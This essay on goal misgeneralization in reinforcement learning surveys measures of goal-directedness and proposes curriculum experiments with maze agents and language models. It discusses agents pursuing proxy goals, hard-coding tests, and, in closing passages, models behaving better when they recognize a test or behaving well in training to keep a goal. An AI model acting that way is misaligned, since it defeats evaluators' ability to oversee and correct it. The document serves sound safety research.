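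The researcher must also write down the proxy goal, which is hard when the agent seems to value several things. For keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. Suppose one mouse collects ten keys and opens one chest, while another collects five keys and opens three chests. With η at 0.1, the first mouse scores 9.1 and the second 4.8. With η at 0.9, they score 1.9 and 3.2. The researcher's choice of η therefore determines which mouse counts as better at pursuing the proxy goal.

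### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues used a more formal test to tell goal misgeneralization from incompetence. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. In one, an "agent" heads for some goal but makes occasional random moves. In the other, a "device" follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is directly in front of it, again with some random moves. For a path τ, the test calculates

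p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d),

where the first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over possible rules d. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, with every open square as a possible goal. They wrote the paths themselves to imitate four kinds of behaviour, instead of taking them from trained agents.

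| Behaviour | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The test clearly separates a policy with the wrong goal from an incapable one, but not from a policy with the right goal, which also scores 0.9999. To distinguish those two, Langosco and colleagues also look at the reward, which is low when the policy goes to the wrong place, and they can compare how well each possible goal explains the policy's path.

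The score is much less useful for tracking skill. The three capable policies score almost the maximum, so further improvement would barely raise it. The scripted paths also leave out the intermediate case that matters most here, a clumsy agent with a firm wrong goal. If such an agent made enough mistakes, the test might classify it as a device, and later training that only improved its navigation would then seem to have given it a goal.

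The test is hardly usable in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for the possible goals are difficult to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Their result is better evidence that the definition makes sense than that researchers could apply it to a robot.

### Performance relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability an agent puts towards a given goal. Their score is

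(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated what the agent could do.

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first had the model separately estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.5 cm and the model's own towers 17 cm, its score would be (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.8.

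Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, did not use their full ability. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks. But when it also had to plan the arrangement, it did no better than models that were worse at building, so its score was lower than theirs. The score also seems to depend on something other than skill. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, it did worse on the two-block task, although its abilities presumably had not changed.

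The same formula could be applied to the mouse. Suppose that a mouse moving at random would reach the cheese first in 10 percent of the two-object levels. Using the counts from the earlier table, the trained mouse's score for the true goal is

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.40 before the extra training, and

(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 0.44 after it.

Its true return has risen by half, but the score has barely moved, which correctly suggests that most of the gain came from skill.

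A low score shows that an agent has ability it isn't using for the goal, but not what it is doing instead. A mouse that prefers dishes and one that gives up early could have the same score. Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt, and that a model may also have picked up goals in training, such as finishing quickly. Recalculating the score with the dish as the goal would help distinguish the two mice. The method also assumes that the agent uses its full ability on the simple tests. If the mouse ignores cheese even when nothing else is in the maze, the method underestimates its ability, which makes its score for the true goal too high.

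An agent can also fail because it has a false belief about where things are. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's map of a grid from its internal activity, including its own position, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But with only four possible moves, some wrong moves must have fit the map by chance. The reconstructed maps were also rough, with only about 70 percent of the squares correct.

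### The cost of training a replacement

A commenter called William_S suggested another measure in reply to Mikulik's post on the two axes of robustness, which had conceded that there was no obvious way to measure them. The proposal has three steps:

1. Infer a reward function from what the agent does in new situations.
2. Train a new agent on that reward until it does as well as the original.
3. Count the training steps this took.

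To use invented numbers, suppose two mice both seek the corner, and reach it in 70 and 95 percent of unfamiliar mazes. A new mouse rewarded for reaching the corner might match the first after 20 million training steps and the second after 90 million. Unlike a success rate, the number of training steps doesn't flatten out near 100 percent, where a few more points may take a great deal of training. William_S suggested this measure because it would depend less on human judgement about what counts as competent.

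The number of steps also depends on the new agent's network and learning algorithm, and partly on luck. Some goals are quicker to learn because they bring more frequent rewards. For example, collecting keys brings rewards more often than opening chests. The measure therefore works best for comparing agents that pursue the same goal.

Inferring the reward is the weakest step. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and that any inference method needs a model of how reward leads to behaviour. If the model assumes that a mouse always acts perfectly, a mouse that gets stuck behind a wall will appear to want to be there. Its lack of skill then becomes part of the inferred goal, and the new mouse would learn to get stuck as well.

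A researcher who has a particular proxy goal in mind can skip this step and reward the new agent for that goal directly. The result is only as good as the guess about the goal, but the researcher can test that guess.

### Changing the environment to separate rival goals

One can test such a guess by finding a situation where two possible goals would lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the course, so the coin was not its main goal. But its goal might have been either to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end. On the ordinary courses, both goals led to the same place.

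The permeable end wall made it possible to test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or to move right. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. This agent kept going right in all 114 trials, so its true rate of stopping is probably below 3 percent.

The critic's estimate of the agent's future reward peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Langosco and colleagues also compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of the courses. The estimates were much higher at the end of a course than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. From these estimates alone, a researcher would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there. Researchers therefore also need to check evidence from inside a network against the agent's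 behaviour.

This experiment still leaves other goals possible. An agent whose goal was to get as far as possible from its starting point would also have run through the wall. A course with much more open ground to the left of the start than to the right could distinguish that goal from moving right. But researchers have to think of a rival goal before they can design a test for it. If two goals call for the same behaviour in every level that a researcher can build, no test of this kind can distinguish them, just as training can't in the lemma by Friedl and colleagues.

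### Whether behaviour can identify a goal at all

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inferring what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. They model an agent's policy as π = p(R), where the reward function R represents what the agent wants and the planner p turns R into actions. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

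For a mouse that always goes to the top-left corner, all of these descriptions fit.

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the corner | Well |
| To reach the cheese | It goes to the corner whatever it wants |
| To stay out of the corner | It always picks the worst action for its goal |
| Nothing | It goes to the corner whatever it wants |

Watching the mouse in more mazes won't help, because the descriptions fit its behaviour equally well in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Choosing the simplest description doesn't help much either. A planner that ignores its goal is only slightly more complex to describe than the behaviour itself, and a mouse that wants the opposite and plans backwards is about as simple as the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner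 or the reward that can't come from observation alone.

Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and the researcher can design its environments. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. A mouse that sees the whole maze and navigates nearly perfectly comes much closer to meeting them.

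Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other, so its behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. Even when the mouse goes to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits the system. They accept that correcting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory resolve some of their puzzle cases, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move.

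A common reply is that researchers can measure behaviour against specific candidate goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this makes the interpretation explicit. That is probably enough for the dispute about curricula. Researchers don't need to know what a mouse ultimately wants to find out whether mice trained on their failures go to an empty corner more often than other mice, or get there more reliably. The comparison would still be informative if the real goal turned out to be the top-left region rather than the exact corner.

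This reply doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the counts still need an assumption of the kind they describe. Researchers who use a mouse's success with dishes to judge its skill at reaching cheese assume that a mouse able to reach a dish on some square could also reach cheese there. This rules out a mouse that wants cheese but can plan routes only to dishes. The assumption seems reasonable in a maze, where the route is the same, and researchers could partly check it by rewarding the mouse for cheese alone and seeing how quickly it learns. It is less safe when the two goals require different skills.

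The counts also don't show whether the mouse wants the dish or mistakes it for cheese, but this doesn't matter for predicting where the mouse will go. A wrong list of candidate goals is a more serious problem. A mouse that follows the left-hand wall will often end up in the corner, and a tester who considers only cheese and corners may record this as a preference for the corner. Moving the mouse's starting point or closing off the route along the wall could expose the mistake.

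## Experiments that could separate the two outcomes

No published experiment appears to have made agents more skilful while holding constant how often training exposes their wrong goal. A failure-targeted curriculum usually changes both, because it selects levels that are harder and more likely to expose the wrong goal. If an agent ends up with a better goal, the cause could be the extra skill, the extra exposure or both. The design proposed below is meant to vary the two separately.

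One experiment uses the task with the cheese and the dish, where the dish is the proxy goal, because a researcher can remove either object to measure the agent's skill separately from its choice of goal.

### Four ways to train the mouse

| Arm | Difficulty of the mazes | Share of distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Whatever the random sampler produces | 1 in 10,000 |
| Difficulty only | Chosen for high regret | 1 in 10,000 |
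| Exposure only | Whatever the random sampler produces | Copied from a full-curriculum run |
| Full curriculum | Chosen for high regret | Whatever the program selects |

The uniform arm uses domain randomization, and the full curriculum arm uses ACCEL with exact regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that when one level in 10,000 was distinguishing, domain randomization left mice with the wrong goal and ACCEL corrected it, so the other two arms can test what causes this difference. At that rate, a run of 200 million steps includes about 160 distinguishing mazes.

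In the difficulty-only arm, the program ranks, stores and edits only ordinary levels, where all the regret comes from poor navigation. It draws a distinguishing level at random once in every 10,000 draws, but never stores or copies it. Restricting only the edits wouldn't be enough, because a program that keeps high-regret levels can still collect distinguishing ones.

The random sampler should produce fairly easy mazes with few walls. If its mazes were already complex, as in one of the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the difficulty-only mice might be no more skilful than the uniform ones, and the comparison would be useless.

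The same code can run all four arms, because domain randomization is equivalent to a curriculum that gives every level the same score, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* points out. Sharing the code removes a common source of false differences between the arms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) cites evidence that two implementations of the same algorithm can give drastically different results with identical settings.

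### Copying the exposure but not the experience

The exposure-only arm is a yoked control, in which each mouse has a partner in the full curriculum. The program records the share of distinguishing levels in each round of the partner's training, and the yoked mouse gets the same share in random mazes. If that share was 5 percent in the partner's round 1,000, it is also 5 percent in the yoked mouse's round 1,000. If the yoked mice end up with goals as good as their partners', the curriculum corrected the goal through exposure, and choosing hard mazes did not contribute to the correction.

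The yoked mouse might learn poorly if it were trained on its partner's recorded experience, though that might seem simpler. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this kind of training with agents that played Atari games. They based their setup on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski and colleagues had an active agent play the game while a passive agent learned from exactly the same data in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn properly. Even when a passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active one, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

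Ostrovski and colleagues mainly blame the network's tendency to misjudge actions that are rare in the data. An agent that acts on such a mistake discovers it, but a passive agent never does. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses the same kind of passive agent as a control for agents that learn a model of their environment. A passive mouse, however, might do badly for reasons unrelated to its goal, so the yoked mouse should choose its own actions and copy only the share.

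Research on classifiers suggests that the exposure-only arm could do surprisingly well. Classifiers often rely on spurious correlations, using features that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere, such as a watery background in pictures of water birds. One remedy, Just Train Twice, trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first model got wrong are repeated many times. This closely resembles training agents on their failures.

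Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared methods such as Just Train Twice with simple ways of balancing the data. They measured a classifier's accuracy on the group of examples it handled worst, such as water birds on land. Just Train Twice averaged 74.1 percent across four datasets. Drawing equally from each class averaged 76.2 percent, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest averaged 78.8 percent, though the last method requires labels for the spurious feature. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) draws on this work to argue that no sophisticated method has a clear advantage over discarding data from the large groups.

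The one large exception was a dataset of sentence pairs, on which a method that continually shifts weight to the group with the highest current error beat all the others by at least 8.4 points. Targeting errors can therefore improve on balancing alone, so the exposure-only arm may not match the full curriculum.

The two arms would still differ in how varied their mazes are. ACCEL fills its buffer with variations on a few distinguishing mazes, whereas the yoked mouse gets a new maze each time. If the yoked mice did better, that variety might be the reason. A researcher could check this by limiting the yoked mice to as many different mazes as their partners had.

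### What each side expects

The numbers in the next table are invented. Competence is how often the mouse reaches a dish when there is nothing else to reach. The last column under each view shows how often it ends up at the dish when the cheese is elsewhere.

| Arm | Competence | Worry: proxy choice rate | Worry: product | Intent inference: proxy choice rate | Intent inference: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
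| Uniform | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Difficulty only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Exposure only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Full curriculum | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The difficulty-only arm is decisive. Pessimists expect these mice to navigate better but choose the dish as often as before, and so reach it more often. People who think more competent agents better understand what is wanted expect these mice to choose the dish less often, even though they see no more distinguishing levels than the uniform mice do.

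A small fall in the choice rate would partly support both sides. If the rate dropped to 0.8, skill would have improved the goal, but the product would still rise from 0.54 to 0.72.

Optimists who rely only on exposure would make the same prediction as the pessimists for this arm. They claim that a curriculum finds distinguishing levels, which the program isn't allowed to do here. The full curriculum would test their claim by showing whether the share of these levels rises and whether the choice rate then falls. The table's predictions depend on the share rising a lot, as it did for ACCEL in the mouse tasks. If it stayed at one in 10,000, the full curriculum would give the same results as the difficulty-only arm, and the exposure-only arm would give the same results as the uniform one.

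A fall in the difficulty-only arm would also need checking, because a mouse that navigates well reaches the cheese whenever it tries and so may learn more from each of the 160 distinguishing levels. Repeating the arm without those levels would rule this out. The mouse in this task has no instruction to read, so a fair test of intent inference has to give it one, as in the variant described below.

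### Harder tests and fair comparisons

Mice from every arm may score close to the maximum in ordinary mazes, which would hide any gain in skill, so the tests need harder mazes. A 13-by-13 grid has room for a single corridor that winds back and forth through 97 squares. Walking its full length takes 96 steps, which fits within a 128-step episode, and the mouse's network can take the maze as input because the grid size is unchanged.

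Rutherford and colleagues used another method to find hard mazes. They drew 10,000 solvable levels, ran an agent ten times on each, and then ran it again on the levels where it did worst. The second run keeps bad luck from being mistaken for lack of skill. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every level would still fail at least four times out of ten on about 130 of the 10,000. For this experiment, a pilot with mice from all four arms could identify the hard mazes, and every arm would then be tested on the same ones. If the pilot used only the uniform mice, the test would consist of mazes that are hard for those mice in particular.

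All arms should learn from the same number of steps. Otherwise, one might do better only because it had more practice. Arms with equal steps can still differ in computing time, so Rutherford and colleagues sometimes gave their own method fewer updates so that it took as long as ACCEL. Equal learning steps are the better main comparison here because the question is about what training teaches, but the uniform arm could also include some runs of twice the length.

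After equal numbers of training steps, mice in the difficulty-only arm will usually be more competent, and a lower choice rate might occur in any mouse at that skill level. To check, a researcher can save copies of each mouse during training and compare those with equal competence. For example, difficulty-only mice might reach a competence of 0.8 after 60 million steps and uniform mice after 180 million. If the choice rates at those points are the same, targeting difficulty has only sped up the usual development.

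This comparison has its own bias, because by then the uniform mice have seen about 140 distinguishing levels and the others about 47, so it can only supplement the comparison at equal steps. The levels used to match competence should be separate from those used to measure choice, and the analysis has to include what happened to any mice that never reached 0.8.

How researchers choose training settings can also distort the result. When Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points for every method. Similarly, the settings that give the best return on ordinary mazes might leave one arm with an unusually bad goal. Researchers should apply the same selection rule to every arm and should not use the final tests to choose settings.

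### A proxy that training never exposes

If the full curriculum stops mice from going to the dish, they may have learned to pursue the cheese, or they may have switched to some other proxy. A researcher can test this by putting a bell on the cheese's square in every training level, including the distinguishing ones, and separating the bell from the cheese only in the tests. A mouse that pursues the bell would then earn full reward throughout training. In a test with only cheese and a dish, it might do badly at reaching either, and in a test that left the bell on the cheese, it would seem to have the right goal.

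A proxy of this kind is less artificial than it may sound. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because spuriousness depends on the correlation's origin, not its strength.

Correcting one proxy can make another worse. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives exactly when it occurs in a simple linear classifier. In that model, the true feature and the shortcuts each have a strength, and the strengths add up. We can apply the same reasoning to the mouse, with invented strengths of 2 for the cheese, 1.5 for the dish and 3 for the bell.

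| Test level | Before the curriculum | After it removes the dish's pull |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and dish together, bell elsewhere | 3.5 against 3, goes to the cheese | 2 against 3, goes to the bell |
| Cheese alone, dish and bell together elsewhere | 2 against 4.5, goes to the bell | 2 against 3, goes to the bell |

In the first level, the dish had been helping the mouse to get the right answer. Let M be the margin by which the right answer wins beforehand, here 0.5, and let s be the strength of the shortcut that training removes, here 1.5. Removing it turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when

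0 < M ≤ s.

The worst case still improves, since the margin in the second level rises from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as training covers more shortcuts, even though accuracy on some groups can fall.

In simulations with 19,200 combinations of shortcuts and groups, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted 99.4 percent of the time, and deep networks trained on images also showed the effect. But when Alavi changed only half of the training examples, just 35 percent of the predicted declines occurred. A curriculum also mixes exposed and unexposed levels, so the effect in mice might be weak.

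The bell tests whether a curriculum that corrects one wrong goal can still make the mice more competent at pursuing another. Suppose the full curriculum almost eliminates the choice of the dish but leaves the choice of the bell at 0.5, while competence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The mice will then reach a bell without cheese 45 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. If they had learned something more general about which objects matter, they should also choose the bell less often, though it is hard to see how they could learn that from levels where going to the bell is always right.

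### How many runs it takes

Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two sets of five. The two averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Colas and colleagues also compared two sets of five runs of the same program, and the results seemed to show that one set came from a better algorithm.

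If s is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of finding one that is. Suppose that s is 0.15 for the proxy choice rate. Detecting a difference of 0.2 then takes 15.7 × 0.0225 / 0.04, or about 9 runs per arm. Halving the difference to 0.1 multiplies the number by four, to about 36. A t-test needs about one more in each case, because it allows for uncertainty about s.

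The larger number of runs is the one to plan for, because pessimists predict no change in the difficulty-only arm and, as Colas and colleagues stress, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With 9 runs per arm, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 0.14, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true fall of 0.1. With 36 runs per arm, the margin is about 0.07, so the same result would rule out a fall of that size.

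The value of s has to come from a pilot, and small pilots tend to underestimate it. In an example from Colas and colleagues, five pilot runs could easily underestimate s by enough that researchers choose 7 runs when they need 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more final runs than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about 10 pilot runs for paired comparisons, which use the standard deviation of the difference within each pair. That would suit the yoked mice and their partners.

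Four arms allow six comparisons, and testing all of them raises the chance of a false positive. Correcting for this by dividing the 5 percent significance threshold by six increases the required sample size from 9 to 14, or from 36 to 55. Naming one main comparison in advance keeps the sample smaller. Here, that comparison is the difficulty-only arm against the uniform arm.

The results should also appear separately for each seed, because an average choice rate of 0.5 could mean that every mouse chooses the dish half the time, or that half the mice always choose it and the others never do. In the second case, training leaves some mice with a firm wrong goal and others without one. The standard deviation would then be about 0.5, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 98 runs per arm.

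The experiment would need a modest amount of computing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one graphics processor for each domain randomization run in this task and 80 minutes for each curriculum run. At those speeds, 36 runs in each of the four arms would take about 144 hours, compared with about 1,200 for their main experiments.

### Adding an instruction

A direct test of intent inference could add a sign to each maze that points to either the cheese or the dish as the rewarded object. The proxy goal is now to go to the dish every time. The experiment should independently vary the sign's informativeness, which is how often it points to the rewarded object, and its agreement with the proxy, which depends on how often the rewarded object is the dish. The next table assumes that the agent navigates perfectly and that each episode ends when it reaches either object.

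| Dish is rewarded | Sign is right | Return from always choosing the dish | Return from following the sign | Chance that the cheese is rewarded when the sign points to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 0.5 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 90 percent | 80 percent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 31 percent |
| 90 percent | 100 percent | 0.9 | 1 | 100 percent |

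The last two rows show why both quantities have to vary. In both, a mouse might go to the dish while the sign points to the cheese. If the sign is right only 80 percent of the time, this is the best choice, because the dish is still more likely to be the rewarded object. If the sign is always right, the same behaviour reflects a wrong goal. An experiment with only one kind of sign could mistake good inference for a wrong goal, or the reverse.

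The same four arms apply, and the levels where the sign points away from the dish distinguish the two outcomes. The program may choose the walls but must leave the sign's errors to chance. If competence helps mice read intent, difficulty-only mice should follow an informative sign more often than uniform mice do and continue to ignore an uninformative one. If they follow both kinds more often, they have only become more inclined to follow any sign.

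A further test could separate reading the sign from acting on it. Some levels would have no dish, only the cheese and a third object, such as an apple, and the mouse would not have learned to favour either. If the mouse follows the sign in these levels but heads for the dish whenever there is one, it can read the sign but doesn't always act on it. This would be a very simple case of understanding a goal without adopting it.

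A demonstration can replace the sign. Before the mouse moves, a scripted bot walks to one of the objects, and the researcher varies how often the bot walks to the right one. The tests should include routes that the bot never took in training, since the mouse might have learned to copy the bot's path and ignore the object at the end of it.

### A version with language models

The optimistic view is more likely to hold for language models, because they can already understand a written request. Comparisons between existing models are confounded, so the experiment would train copies of one base model with two curricula.

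The tasks could be programming problems with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The true goal is to write the program that the specification describes, and the proxy goal is to write the program that the visible tests imply. In ordinary tasks, these are the same program. In distinguishing tasks, one visible test contradicts the specification. The reward would always come from hidden tests that follow the specification and use other inputs, so a model would gain nothing by hard-coding the visible tests' answers.

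The uniform arm draws tasks at random, while the difficulty-only arm picks the ordinary tasks on which the current model falls furthest short. Both arms contain the same small share of distinguishing tasks. The task generator can write a working solution for every problem, so the best possible reward is known, and regret (the gap between that reward and the model's) can be calculated without relying on the model's past successes.

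Tasks with only a specification and tasks with only tests would measure the agent's skill at each goal separately. Tasks where the specification and the tests conflict would measure which goal the agent chooses. Comments in the code could serve as the unexposed proxy because they would always match the specification during training. Some of the final tasks would then contain an outdated comment that contradicts the specification.

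*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of research tasks for AI agents that offers some guidance on how to build such a set. Goldie and colleagues criticize existing collections for grading agents on the same problems they worked on, and for containing tasks so hard or so easy that every agent gets a similar score. Their generator can adjust the difficulty, and it creates the final test only after the agent has finished its work. The agents' algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones the agents had used. Goldie and colleagues also found that instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in fields the tuning had not included.

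This suggests holding back whole kinds of conflict from both curricula, not just individual problems. If every conflict in training concerned how to round numbers, a model could learn to stop relying on tests about rounding but keep relying on all the others. The two curricula also need equally varied tasks, because greater variety in one could produce a better goal by itself.

The experiment would be worth repeating with a smaller and a larger model. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks made more errors on the worst-performing group when training gave rare examples extra weight, but fewer when it discarded common examples until the groups were equal in size. Greater capacity may therefore help a model's goal in some setups and harm it in others, so a result at one model size and one share of distinguishing tasks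 could be reversed at another.

Additional runs from the same base model would show how much chance affects the later training, but they would all inherit that model's habits, so thirty-six runs from one base model provide little evidence about a different one. A capable model might also recognize that a contradictory test is meant to check its behavior, and behave better than it would for a real user.

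### Results that would fit neither side

Training on hard but ordinary mazes might make mice choose the dish more often than before, because every success in an ordinary maze also rewards going to a dish. Brown and Young found that agents valued a feature more strongly when a second stage of training repeated it. Pessimists assume that such practice increases skill and leaves the preference unchanged. If it strengthened the preference too, the product of skill and preference would rise for both reasons.

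The exposure-only mice might also lose their wrong goal while their partners in the full curriculum kept it, even though both groups saw the same share of distinguishing levels. This would probably be because the partners' mazes were too hard. A mouse that tries for the cheese and gets lost earns no more than one that goes to the dish, so the reward wouldn't favor switching goals. The added difficulty would then counteract the exposure, and a better curriculum would introduce distinguishing levels in easy mazes first.

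Alternatively, the mice might reach each object reliably when it is alone but often reach neither when both are present. Such mice would neither have a corrected goal nor pursue a wrong one competently.

A clear result in these mazes would still leave much of the dispute open. The researchers would know the proxy, the right reward and the exact regret for every level, whereas developers of more complex systems usually lack at least one of these. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape over colour to the kind of network they used, and the mouse's preferences could depend just as much on such details.

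A rise in the product would show that training on failures can make an agent more effective at pursuing a wrong goal, but not how much harm this would do outside a maze, where the skills needed for the two goals may overlap less. A fall would not show what a curriculum would do to a system that can behave well in training in order to keep its goal, because the mouse doesn't know that it is in training and can't do this.
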